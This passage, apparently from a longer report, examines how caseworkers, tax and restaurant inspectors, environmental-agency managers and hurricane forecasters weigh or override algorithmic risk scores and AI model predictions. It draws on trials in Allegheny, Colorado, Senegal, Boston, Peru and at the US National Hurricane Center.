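*Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties where the researchers could see everything the judges saw. In Dane County, a defence lawyer could mention a job or a family that appeared in no database, so a researcher could not tell whether a judge had overridden the score because of good information or a bad guess. The Utah judges made their first decision about release and bail online, without a live hearing. They worked from the charges, the police affidavit, any criminal history search they chose to run and, for a randomly chosen group of defendants, the Public Safety Assessment. If a Utah judge overrides the score and turns out to be right, the information that justified the override should be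 in the file.

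## Risk scores in child protection

Child protection workers who answer calls about possible neglect hear the caller describe what is happening to a child now. The risk scores in this section use little or none of that information. The best known is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports to investigate. All the tools in this section are statistical models, not language models.

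### What a call screener hears and sees

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the state's definition of abuse. Staff have discretion over other reports, which mostly concern neglect. A call screener recommends whether to investigate, or "screen in", a report, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied almost 80,000 of these discretionary reports. Callers alleged inadequate physical care in 29% of them and drug or alcohol misuse by a carer in 22%. About one caller in eight was anonymous.

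The screener can also look up each family member's past contact with child protection, the courts, the jail and other services. Before 2016 the county gave little guidance on how to use these records and could not tell whether a screener had read them. Screeners did not find out what later happened to the families, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

The tool turns the records into a score from 1 to 20. Its first version, in use until November 2018, had two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. The screen showed the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. Later versions predict only removal from the home.

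For the highest scores, the default is to investigate. In the first version, a foster care score of 18 or more produced the label "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could override this by documenting a reason. Later versions apply this default only if at least one child is 16 or under, and show a notice instead of the score. They also recommend against investigating if the score is below 11 and no child is under 12. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners can reject that recommendation without a supervisor's approval.

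Screeners can form their own view before they see the risk score. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) describe screeners assessing the report and making a recommendation before they run the tool. The supervisor then sees the report and the score together.

### When the displayed score was wrong

For roughly the first year and a half, a technical fault made the tool display some incorrect scores. Database queries returned zeros for some inputs, so part of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the incorrect ones.

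Workers clearly paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of discretionary reports both before and after it arrived, but they chose differently once they had it. They investigated 71% of the reports that the corrected score would label mandatory, up from 58% before the tool.

They investigated 66% of the reports that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those where the label was a mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

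This is good evidence against the most extreme automation bias. Workers who always followed the displayed score would have investigated reports with the same score equally often, whether or not it was right. The actual workers could do better because they had heard the call and still had access to the correct records.

It is weaker evidence that people catch an algorithm's mistakes in general. Workers still investigated most of the families that the tool had wrongly labelled. Many of these families probably had scores only slightly below the limit, so workers would have investigated some of them anyway, and we can't tell how many investigations the wrong labels caused.

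A score also counts as "wrong" here only if it differs from what the model should have displayed. Workers who read the same records the model used would tend to agree with the corrected score even if it misstated the family's risk. Some recalculated scores also reflected later changes to the records, such as a different person being named as the alleged perpetrator. If an investigation led to such a change, the original score would look too low because staff had investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

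These workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had done the job before the scores were introduced. Newer staff might therefore miss a similar fault, although following the score is not a mistake when the score is right.

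Staff declined to investigate about a third of the reports that the screen labelled mandatory, overriding the tool far more often than the Polish clerks did. Needing a supervisor's approval may discourage overrides less in Allegheny because supervisors there decide all the other cases too.

### Two readings of the racial gap

About half of the discretionary reports in Allegheny involve a Black child, although 13.5% of the county's people are Black. Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical rule under which the county would investigate every report with a score of 15 or more and no others. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71% of the Black children reported and 51% of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the workers' decisions was 9 points.

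In April 2022 the county supplied corrected data, and the same team repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table uses the corrected data to show the share of children in each group whom the county investigated or would have investigated. The last row is calculated from the published counts of mandatory labels.

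| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, investigating at 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, investigating only "mandatory" reports | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The workers' gap is still much smaller than either rule's, but the size of the difference depends on the threshold. Cheng and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 partly because about as many children would then be investigated under the rule as under the workers' decisions. In the corrected data, about 59% of these children would be investigated under the rule, compared with about 47% under the workers' decisions.

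The correction also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the score alone was right more often than workers who used it (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the second it was right less often (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They counted a decision to investigate as right if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the child again, and both outcomes depend partly on whether the county investigated.

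Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped to build the tool, object that the comparison with a score-only rule is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the score to decide alone. They compare workers' decisions before and after the tool arrived. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. This gap then narrowed by 3.3 points, mostly among high-scoring reports, where investigating is often the default. The racial gap in removals from home within three months also fell by about half.

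Cheng and colleagues credit the workers with correcting the algorithm, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the algorithm with correcting the workers. Both could be right, because the first paper compares workers who use the score with the score alone, and the second compares them with workers who have no score. An agency needs to know how its staff do without a score when it decides whether to adopt one, and what the score would do alone when it decides whether to let staff override it.

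The evidence that the tool narrowed the gap is weaker than the evidence that the workers' gap was smaller than the score's. In the corrected data, the gap barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after. Rittenhouse and colleagues find a bigger fall, perhaps because they count reports instead of children and start in 2010 instead of 2015. Their estimate would overstate the tool's effect if the gap was already shrinking before 2016, but they report that investigation rates for the two groups had followed similar trends until then.

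A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, since families may differ in how much danger their children face. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that unnecessary investigations and missed cases both became less common for Black and white children. They judge this by whether the child was later removed from home. Removal usually indicates serious concern, but the same child protection system whose fairness is in question decides which children to remove.

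### How workers interpret the score

Workers seem to have used the score in some cases and set it aside in others. If they had averaged it with their own judgement, we'd expect the racial gap to move towards the score's wider gap, but it didn't. In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched nine call screeners and four supervisors at work and interviewed them about how they used the score.

Several workers described the score as extra information rather than a starting point. In one case, a friend had reported a single mother of four for drug use and general neglect. The screener considered the score of 11 low but recommended an investigation because of the combination of drugs, young children, dental problems and a recent report of truancy. The screener would have let any one or two of these pass. In another case, the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, and the screener saw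 no use in investigating the family.

The screeners complained mainly that the tool used the family's history but not what the caller had just said. One said that the score would not change even if a caller reported that a father had killed the mother in front of the children. Another described a family that the county had just investigated and found to be coping. An anonymous caller then repeated the same allegation, and the score was high again. Like Professor Glotz's broken leg, these are good reasons to override the score.

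Workers also adjusted for how they thought the tool used the records. Nine of the 13 said it scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. One screener said a family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance. But the version in use since 2018 no longer used welfare benefits as an input. The screener could still have been partly right, since other public records may be more common among poor families. Workers who correct for a bias that the designers have already reduced may overcorrect, and they would have trouble noticing if they never learn how cases turn out.

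Some workers thought about race when they judged how much to trust a report. Five screeners said that people report Black families too readily, or that the county's records reflect racial bias. Others said they did not consider race. The researchers had shown the workers figures on the racial gap before asking about fairness, which may have influenced their answers. All the workers were also describing their practice years after the decisions in the statistical analysis.

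Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, which analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions instead of relying on workers' own explanations. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When the score conflicted with their own decision, they seldom changed the decision, and they explained the difference by pointing to the score's emphasis on history and lack of context. They did not oppose algorithms on principle. They may have been soundly judging a limited tool or conveniently dismissing any score they disagreed with, and only the children's later outcomes could help to tell which.

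### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured such outcomes in a large Colorado county. The county's tool came from the team that built Allegheny's and also gave scores from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years. It did not use the current allegation. If we pick one child who later enters foster care and one who doesn't, the tool gives the first child the higher score about 76% of the time. The figure for Allegheny's tool is 72%.

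In this county, teams of about five people meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly chose the households whose scores a team could see, and each household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score, but no score triggered a default decision. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

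Grimon and Mills then followed the children in hospital records. Children whose scores were available to the team had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The margin of error runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%. An index combining six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 of a standard deviation, which is just statistically significant by the usual test. The researchers had registered the six outcomes beforehand but not how they would combine them. All six improved, so the tool probably helped, though by an uncertain amount. The trial found no clear effect on further reports or on removals from home.

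The racial results are much less certain. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than a non-Black child with a similar score. With it, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The gaps in hospital-recorded harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also seemed to shrink by 50 to 80%, but these changes could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers have since traced to a problem with a statistical software command.

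### Help from a score that teams didn't follow

The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated children with high scores about as often as children with low scores, whether or not they could see the scores. An earlier draft reported that the tool made them slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. That result disappeared when Grimon and Mills excluded 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody consulted the tool.

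Ignoring a high score can make sense. State law may require an investigation because of what the caller says, whatever the family's history. And 30% of the children with the highest score had already been through an investigation in the previous year, so another might add little. The score predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home, but the team has to judge how much good a visit would do, much as job centre staff have to judge who would benefit most from a programme.

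Yet the teams chose better with the tool. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat less harm recorded by hospitals later, which suggests the teams missed fewer children in danger.

Grimon and Mills think that because the score summarised the family's past, the teams could concentrate on other information, such as what had changed. When the score was available, the meeting notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The health benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

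This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The changes in wording were small, and the one for siblings and custody could be due to chance. Teams read out a score for each child in the household, so the note-taker might have mentioned more of the children even if the team reasoned the same way. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded people to consider the family's history.

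If they are right, the weight of advice can miss much of what advice does, because the teams hardly moved towards the score on average. A colleague who says "this family has been here before" can improve a discussion even if nobody adopts their conclusion. An agency that counted only how often its staff agreed with the score might decide that they were getting nothing from it.

Workers in Northampton County did act more on high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation there with 4,752 child referrals, in which supervisors received a score alongside the case records. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps. The results may differ from Colorado's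 because Northampton's trial concerned investigations, where staff can learn more about a family and offer services, while the Colorado teams only decided whether to send an investigator.

### Arbitrary differences between scores

Giving a score little weight protects an official from its arbitrary features as well as its mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports an admissions experiment covering 19,545 applications to a selective American university in 2022. The researchers trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications and randomly varied which of the two equally defensible scores officers saw. Officers did not know which model a score came from.

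The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. In those cases, admission was 0.42 percentage points more likely when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which model's score they saw.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, and the margin of error includes an increase of about 1 percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. In nearly half of the disagreements, the scores also differed by only one step out of ten, which might not sway even someone who took the score seriously. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that officers were simply admitting people according to the score.

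It also can't show whether the officers were right to resist. If two scores disagree only because of their training data, an expert should not let the choice between them determine a person's future. But an expert who barely reacts to such differences may also underreact to meaningful ones. The Colorado trial suggests that seeing a score may still help people even when the exact number has little effect on what they decide.

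### Discretion, legitimacy and the tool in 2026

Human discretion may matter to people even where it does not improve the decision. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) describes survey experiments in Finland in which 842 senior public administrators and 3,245 citizens judged automated decision-making in child protection. Both groups considered it more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when a human had discretion over the decision. The effects were larger among the administrators. Perhaps administrators know better what rules and records leave out, or value discretion because officials like them exercise it. The surveys did not measure whether the procedure protected children.

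In Allegheny County, the score still informs staff and a person decides. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services said as of October 2026 that the tool was in use and that it supports professional judgement without replacing it. The department has also helped other places consider similar tools, and in 2024 it published a summary of a second evaluation by Stanford researchers.

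The county's description of the score has changed, however. Allegheny County (2019) described it as the likelihood that a child would later be placed in foster care. The county's 2026 page calls it the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Rittenhouse and colleagues, writing in 2026 about the most recent version they knew of, still describe it as a prediction of court-ordered removal. Harm and removal are related, but a child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home. A screener who reads the score as a direct estimate of harm would give it more weight than a prediction of removal deserves.

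## Algorithms and inspectors in tax, food safety and environmental enforcement

Inspection agencies can check an algorithm's advice more directly than courts or child protection offices can. A tax office can't audit every firm, and a health department can't visit every restaurant in a month. If inspectors pick some places to visit and an algorithm picks others, the agency can count the unpaid tax or hygiene violations found in each group and get some idea of who picked better. Researchers made this comparison in Senegal and Boston. In Peru, they compared an algorithm with managers at a related task, assigning environmental cases to analysts. The systems in all three places were formulas, statistical models or scheduling programs, not language models.

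These counts can be misleading, because what inspectors find depends partly on how hard they look. Suppose a firm on the inspector's own list is hiding 100 million francs in tax, and the inspector finds 60% of it. A firm on the algorithm's list is hiding 120 million, but the inspector works less on that case and finds 40%. The audits turn up 60 million and 48 million francs, so the inspector seems to have picked better, although the algorithm picked the bigger evader.

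### Choosing firms to audit in Senegal

Before 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose all the firms they audited. They had rules of thumb, such as avoiding small or recently audited firms, but no formula. In *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which about half of the audits in the participating tax offices were selected by risk score and most of the rest by inspectors.

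The score combined discrepancies and anomalies. A discrepancy is a mismatch between a firm's tax return and what others report about it, such as when the firm declares lower sales than its customers report. An anomaly is something unusual for a firm of that size and industry, such as a very low profit rate. The researchers used an explicit formula so that inspectors could understand it, and because there were too few records of past audits to make much use of machine learning.

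In the trial registered as *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), inspectors drew up their lists without seeing the algorithm's, as the registration specified. Only about one in twenty of the firms picked by either method was on both lists, so inspectors mostly passed over the firms that the algorithm scored as riskiest. Either the inspectors judged risk poorly or the score left out much of what they knew.

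*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that audits selected by an algorithm detected 47% less evasion than those selected by inspectors and were less cost-effective. Inspectors were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the algorithm had selected the firm, which may explain part of the shortfall. For example, if inspectors carried out 80% of the audits they selected and 63% of those the algorithm selected, the algorithm's selections would uncover 21% less evasion even if its firms were hiding just as much.

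The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the estimate has changed a lot between versions. The 2022 draft found no significant difference in the amounts that audits required firms to pay. In an earlier version of the 2025 paper, Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89%. Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) give the 47% figure in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. World Bank staff have checked that the code produces the paper's results, but most of the data are confidential, so outsiders can't easily find out why the estimate changed. The finding that inspectors carried out more of their own audits is safer than any particular figure for how much more they found.

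In a 2024 seminar abstract, the economist Anne Brockmeyer reported that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. This is compatible with the later finding that they were less cost-effective, because an audit that finds 47% less evasion would have to cost 47% less to be equally cost-effective.

### What the inspectors knew

Much of the information the algorithm needed did not exist. The tax office had third-party data, such as customs records and government payments, for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the 2022 draft, the algorithm was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion among firms with such data, but less likely among other firms. Bachas and colleagues later estimated that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately, so the formula's simplicity was probably not the main problem.

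Inspectors also chose bigger firms, which reported 50 to 80% more revenue than the firms the algorithm chose. The algorithm compared firms with others of similar size, so it was good at finding firms that looked unusual for their size. But a firm that hides 10% of a large tax bill may owe more than one that hides half of a small bill. An office that wants revenue has good reason to prefer the larger firm, and it could have built that preference into the score.

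Another possible explanation is that inspectors put more effort into the cases they had chosen. Managers pressed them to work equally hard on both lists, but the experiment did not change the inspectors' pay or career incentives. According to Brockmeyer, recorded differences between the firms do not explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits. The inspectors may have known something about these firms that was in no database, or they may just have preferred their own choices.

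A second part of the experiment came closer to giving inspectors advice. For some desk audits, which a single inspector does from the office, the researchers told the inspector which warning signs the algorithm had detected, and sometimes supplied the firm's data in a spreadsheet. Bachas and colleagues found that this made inspectors more likely to start the audit but did not significantly increase what they uncovered. Inspectors may have been more willing to pursue a case when they could see the reason for it, or the spreadsheet may have saved them work.

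People often want to limit inspectors' discretion because inspectors who choose their own targets can spare friends or threaten firms to get bribes. But in Senegal, letting the algorithm choose did not reduce corruption. The same inspectors still carried out the audits and dealt with the firms, which gave them other opportunities for corruption.

### Property values in Dakar and audits in Italy

Officials' knowledge was less useful for another Senegalese tax. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, found that an algorithm valued properties in Dakar, the capital, more accurately than officials did. Following the algorithm strictly also worked better than combining its estimates with officials' discretion. Officials did worse because they knew too little, not because they colluded with owners. For a given tax bill, taxpayers did not mind whether an algorithm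 had set it.

The two results probably differ because the tasks do. A property's value depends largely on things a database can hold, such as its size and location, but a firm that evades tax has good reason to keep the evidence out of the records.

With better data, an algorithm can also improve audit selection. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* reports that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with an algorithm's picks raises detected evasion by as much as 38%, and the evaded tax that taxpayers pay back by 29%. The audits were Italian, according to the IGC, an economic policy research centre.

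The test in the Italian study was easier for the algorithm than the one in Senegal. In Senegal, the algorithm chose half the audits, so its picks were measured against inspectors' good choices as well as their bad ones. When only 10% of audits are swapped, the algorithm's best picks need only beat the inspectors' worst, which is possible even where inspectors are better on average. Senegal might therefore still gain from letting the algorithm choose a small share of the audits, although the experiment did not test this. Many tax offices face the same choice. The IGC cites a finding by the Commonwealth Association of Tax Administrators that 80% of tax authorities had AI-based processes, or were close to having them, by the end of 2025.

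### Choosing restaurants in Boston

Boston's restaurant inspectors overrode algorithms that predicted better than they did. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of predicting which restaurants had health violations. Inspectors made their own predictions. A simple algorithm used each restaurant's average number of past violations. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, used past violations and data from the review site Yelp. The department took the restaurants each method rated riskiest, put them in random order and gave them to inspectors as lists to guide their visits.

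The restaurants the algorithms picked had over 50% more violations than those the inspectors picked. Nearly all of this gain came from using the city's past records, since the simple average did almost as well as the random forest. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit a restaurant that an algorithm had recommended as one they had ranked highly themselves.

Suppose half the restaurants on an inspector's list are the inspector's own picks, which average 2 violations, and half are the algorithm's, which average 3. If the inspector visits two of their own picks for every one of the algorithm's, the average is 2.33 violations per visit. The department gets a third of the improvement it would have had from visiting only the algorithm's picks.

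An inspector might have a good reason to accept finding fewer violations per visit, so Glaeser and colleagues checked whether the overrides reduced travel, helped clear overdue inspections, or targeted serious violations and popular restaurants. They found little evidence of improvement on any of these. In the published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) give the inspectors slightly more credit, concluding that they overrode the algorithms partly to serve other aims of the department, but without improving outcomes.

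Algorithm aversion is an unlikely explanation, because the department did not tell inspectors that an algorithm had produced any of the recommendations. Favours to restaurant owners are also unlikely, since the department moved inspectors to a new neighbourhood every two years. Glaeser and colleagues found some exploratory evidence that inspectors rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own ideas about which kinds of restaurant have violations. This resembles selective adherence, although the beliefs were about restaurants, not groups of people. Inspectors may also have recognised the restaurants they had ranked highly and trusted those more.

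Other American cities give inspectors similar freedom. All 55 inspection departments that Kim and colleagues interviewed let inspectors decide a great deal about where to go. In the 29 interviews for the earlier draft, departments that had tried algorithms had abandoned them for simpler approaches. Most of the others thought they lacked the data or the technical skill. The Boston result suggests that they need less of both than they think, since a department can average its past violations in a spreadsheet. It would still have to persuade inspectors to use the averages.

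### Assigning cases in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, tested an algorithm that replaced a manager's judgement altogether. The agency's legal analysts prepare charges against firms that may have broken environmental rules, consider the firms' replies and draft the decisions. The agency must drop any case it does not finish within nine months of notifying the firm of the charges, or twelve months with an extension. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) studies what happened in 2023, when the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts to clear a large backlog.

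Managers normally decided which analyst got which case. The algorithm instead assigned the cases within each industry at random, dividing them evenly among analysts. It then calculated which cases each analyst had time to finish and drew up a schedule. It repeated this 100 times with new random assignments, and the agency kept the schedule under which analysts would finish the most cases by the end of the year.

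The experiment covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Fifty-six analysts, chosen at random, got the algorithm's lists, while managers assigned cases to the other 39. Separately, the researchers displayed the algorithm's suggested completion dates on randomly selected cases. Analysts had to follow the lists but could treat the dates as advice.

By the end of 2023, analysts had finished 44% of the cases that managers had assigned, compared with 38% of the algorithm's. (The paper gives 40% as the managers' figure, but that is the average for both groups.) The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points, after adjusting for differences between cases and analysts. The margins of error come from the published standard errors.

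| Effect on finishing a case by the end of 2023 | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's list instead of a manager's, all cases | −5.0 | ±5.1 |
| Algorithm's list, cases that were not complex | −0.8 | ±6.7 |
| Additional effect of the algorithm's list on complex cases | −8.7 | ±10.0 |
| Suggested date, all cases | +4.4 | ±4.7 |
| Suggested date, managers' lists only | +5.3 | ±5.9 |
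| Suggested date, algorithm's lists only | +0.5 | ±10.2 |

Every margin of error includes zero, so the experiment suggests these effects without establishing them. The researchers had predicted before the trial that the algorithm would speed up the work, so they were not looking for a result that favoured managers.

Their explanation is that managers gave more of the complex cases to experienced analysts. When managers made the lists, a case on an experienced analyst's list was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than one on a less experienced analyst's list. When the algorithm made them, the difference was 3 points, which could be due to chance. The algorithm's lists also seem to have done worse mainly on complex cases, as we'd expect if some of those cases had gone to analysts who weren't ready for them.

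Ferreira and Cermeño León think managers used knowledge that is hard to put in a database, such as how well an analyst writes or copes with pressure. That may be true, but the matching they demonstrate uses years of experience, which the agency had on file. The algorithm ignored experience and effectively assigned cases at random. It also ran before the agency had hired some of the analysts, so it could not have considered their strengths. An algorithm that gave complex cases to experienced staff might have kept much of the managers' advantage.

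It is also unclear how much the matching helped. After the same adjustments, experienced analysts were no more likely than others to finish cases on time. Managers could still have gained by using them where experience matters most, but the paper doesn't test this directly. Managers may have done better in the trial than they normally would, because they had fewer analysts than usual to think about. The agency also cancelled more of the managers' lists than the algorithm's before the start (7 of 46, compared with 2 of 58), which could have made the groups less alike.

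The suggested dates seemed to help only analysts whose managers had chosen their cases, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Analysts may also have simply done the dated cases first. The best test of this is among analysts with the algorithm's lists, who were randomly assigned to see dates on all of their cases or only half. Those who saw more dates did not finish noticeably more cases overall, so suggested dates may affect the order in which analysts work more than the number of cases they finish.

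### When private knowledge justifies an override

Private knowledge, meaning what an official knows that is not in the data, can justify an override, but not every official has it. Senegal's inspectors probably did, since they did best with firms on which the tax office had little outside information. Boston's inspectors had less opportunity to acquire it because they moved to a new neighbourhood every two years. Moving made it harder to befriend restaurant owners, but also to learn which kitchens were dirty. The algorithms had data on each restaurant's past violations.

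If officials override an algorithm for convenience, the overrides should save them some work. Boston's overrides did not noticeably reduce travel, so habit seems the better explanation there. Convenience is harder to rule out in Senegal. Inspectors had to look into a firm's audit history and accounts before proposing it for a full audit, which a team carries out at the firm's premises over weeks or months. If the algorithm chose a firm they didn't know, they would have had to do this research again. In the 2022 draft, inspectors were more reluctant to start the algorithm's full audits than its desk audits. This fits the convenience explanation, but inspectors might also be choosier about audits that take longer.

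An agency could separate these motives better if inspectors wrote down their reason before each override. If an inspector writes that a restaurant changed hands last month, the agency can check that, and over time it could count how often overrides for that reason turn up more violations. Meehl suggested much the same for experts who claim to have spotted an exception.

When inspectors override an algorithm, usually nobody visits the place it recommended, so any violations there go unrecorded. Suppose Boston inspectors visited only the five restaurants on an algorithm's list of ten that looked worst to them. If those five averaged 3 violations and the other five would have averaged 1, the recorded average would be 3 instead of the full list's 2, and the algorithm would get credit for the inspectors' judgement. Glaeser and colleagues considered this possibility and found little evidence that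 it could explain the algorithms' full advantage.

In Senegal, the bias could go in either direction. Inspectors may have skipped firms they knew to be honest, which would make the rest of the algorithm's list look better than it was. Or they may have skipped firms with complicated accounts, where there was more to find. Peru's main result avoids the problem, because the agency could see whether analysts finished each case by the deadline. But fines exist only for finished cases, so the lack of a clear difference in fines is weak evidence that the two groups' decisions were equally sound.

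Random inspections can fill part of this gap. Senegal's programme included random desk audits, which show how much evasion inspectors find at an ordinary firm. To learn whether overrides are justified, an agency would need to visit a random sample of the places its inspectors chose to skip. The inspectors on those visits should not know who picked each place, or they might look harder at their own choices.

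## AI models beside human forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts hurricanes and weaker tropical storms in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Since 2025 it has used AI models alongside older kinds of model. The AI models learn weather patterns from decades of data, and are neither simple risk scores nor language models. The Center's forecasters find out within days how every prediction they received turned out, including the ones they set aside, whereas an inspection agency seldom learns what was wrong at the places its inspectors skipped.

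### How the Center makes a forecast

While a storm is active, the Center issues an official forecast every six hours. It gives the position of the storm's centre and its strongest sustained wind at eight points in time, from 12 hours to five days ahead. The forecaster has about three hours to write it and starts from the predictions of many models. Dynamical models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers, while statistical models rely on how past storms behaved.

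Some of these predictions arrive too late. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report*, the Center's review of its 2025 season, that the main American model finishes each run about an hour after the forecast it should inform. The Center therefore uses the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

Forecasters also have consensus aids, which combine several models, most simply by averaging them. A corrected consensus, such as the Center's HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and tries to remove its usual bias. Suppose one model's winds have been 20 knots too low on average and another's 5 knots too high, and they now predict 70 and 100 knots. A plain average is 85. Correcting each model first gives 90 and 95, and weighting then puts the result closer to the corrected figure from whichever model has been more accurate.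 A caseworker or judge has to decide by intuition how much weight to give each adviser.

The forecaster can depart from all of these aids and explains the choice in a public discussion. In August 2026, for example, the National Hurricane Center wrote that its forecast track for Tropical Storm Iselle lay between HCCA and the average of Google DeepMind's AI predictions.

The Center issues watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds or storm surge are expected and warnings about 36 hours before, but local officials decide whether to order evacuations. The official forecast is therefore expert advice too, and AI predictions reach those officials mostly through it.

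### How the AI models have scored

In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, who heads the Center's operations, says forecasters began using AI models in late June 2025. In 2026 the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids.

DeepMind trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms, and published the results in *Nature* in August 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues' figures for 2025 compare it with the human forecasters as well as with other models. The table gives average errors in nautical miles (1.85 km each) for the storm's position and in knots for its wind speed.

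| Ocean and lead time | Position: official | Position: DeepMind | Position: HCCA | Wind: official | Wind: DeepMind | Wind: HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 2 days | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
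| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

DeepMind's error on Atlantic tracks at three days was 18% smaller than the official one, though Cangialosi and colleagues describe its advantage on Atlantic tracks as slight. The official error was only 5% below its average for the previous five years. The forecasters were about as accurate as DeepMind on wind speed in the Atlantic and clearly more accurate in the eastern Pacific.

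DeepMind's model improves on human forecasters by less than the full day of accuracy that DeepMind reports. Its three-day error in the Atlantic matches the official forecast's error at about 63 hours, interpolated between the published lead times, a gain of 9 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the gain over the official forecast is about 15 hours. The gain over the European physics-based model in the Atlantic is 23 hours, close to the reported day.

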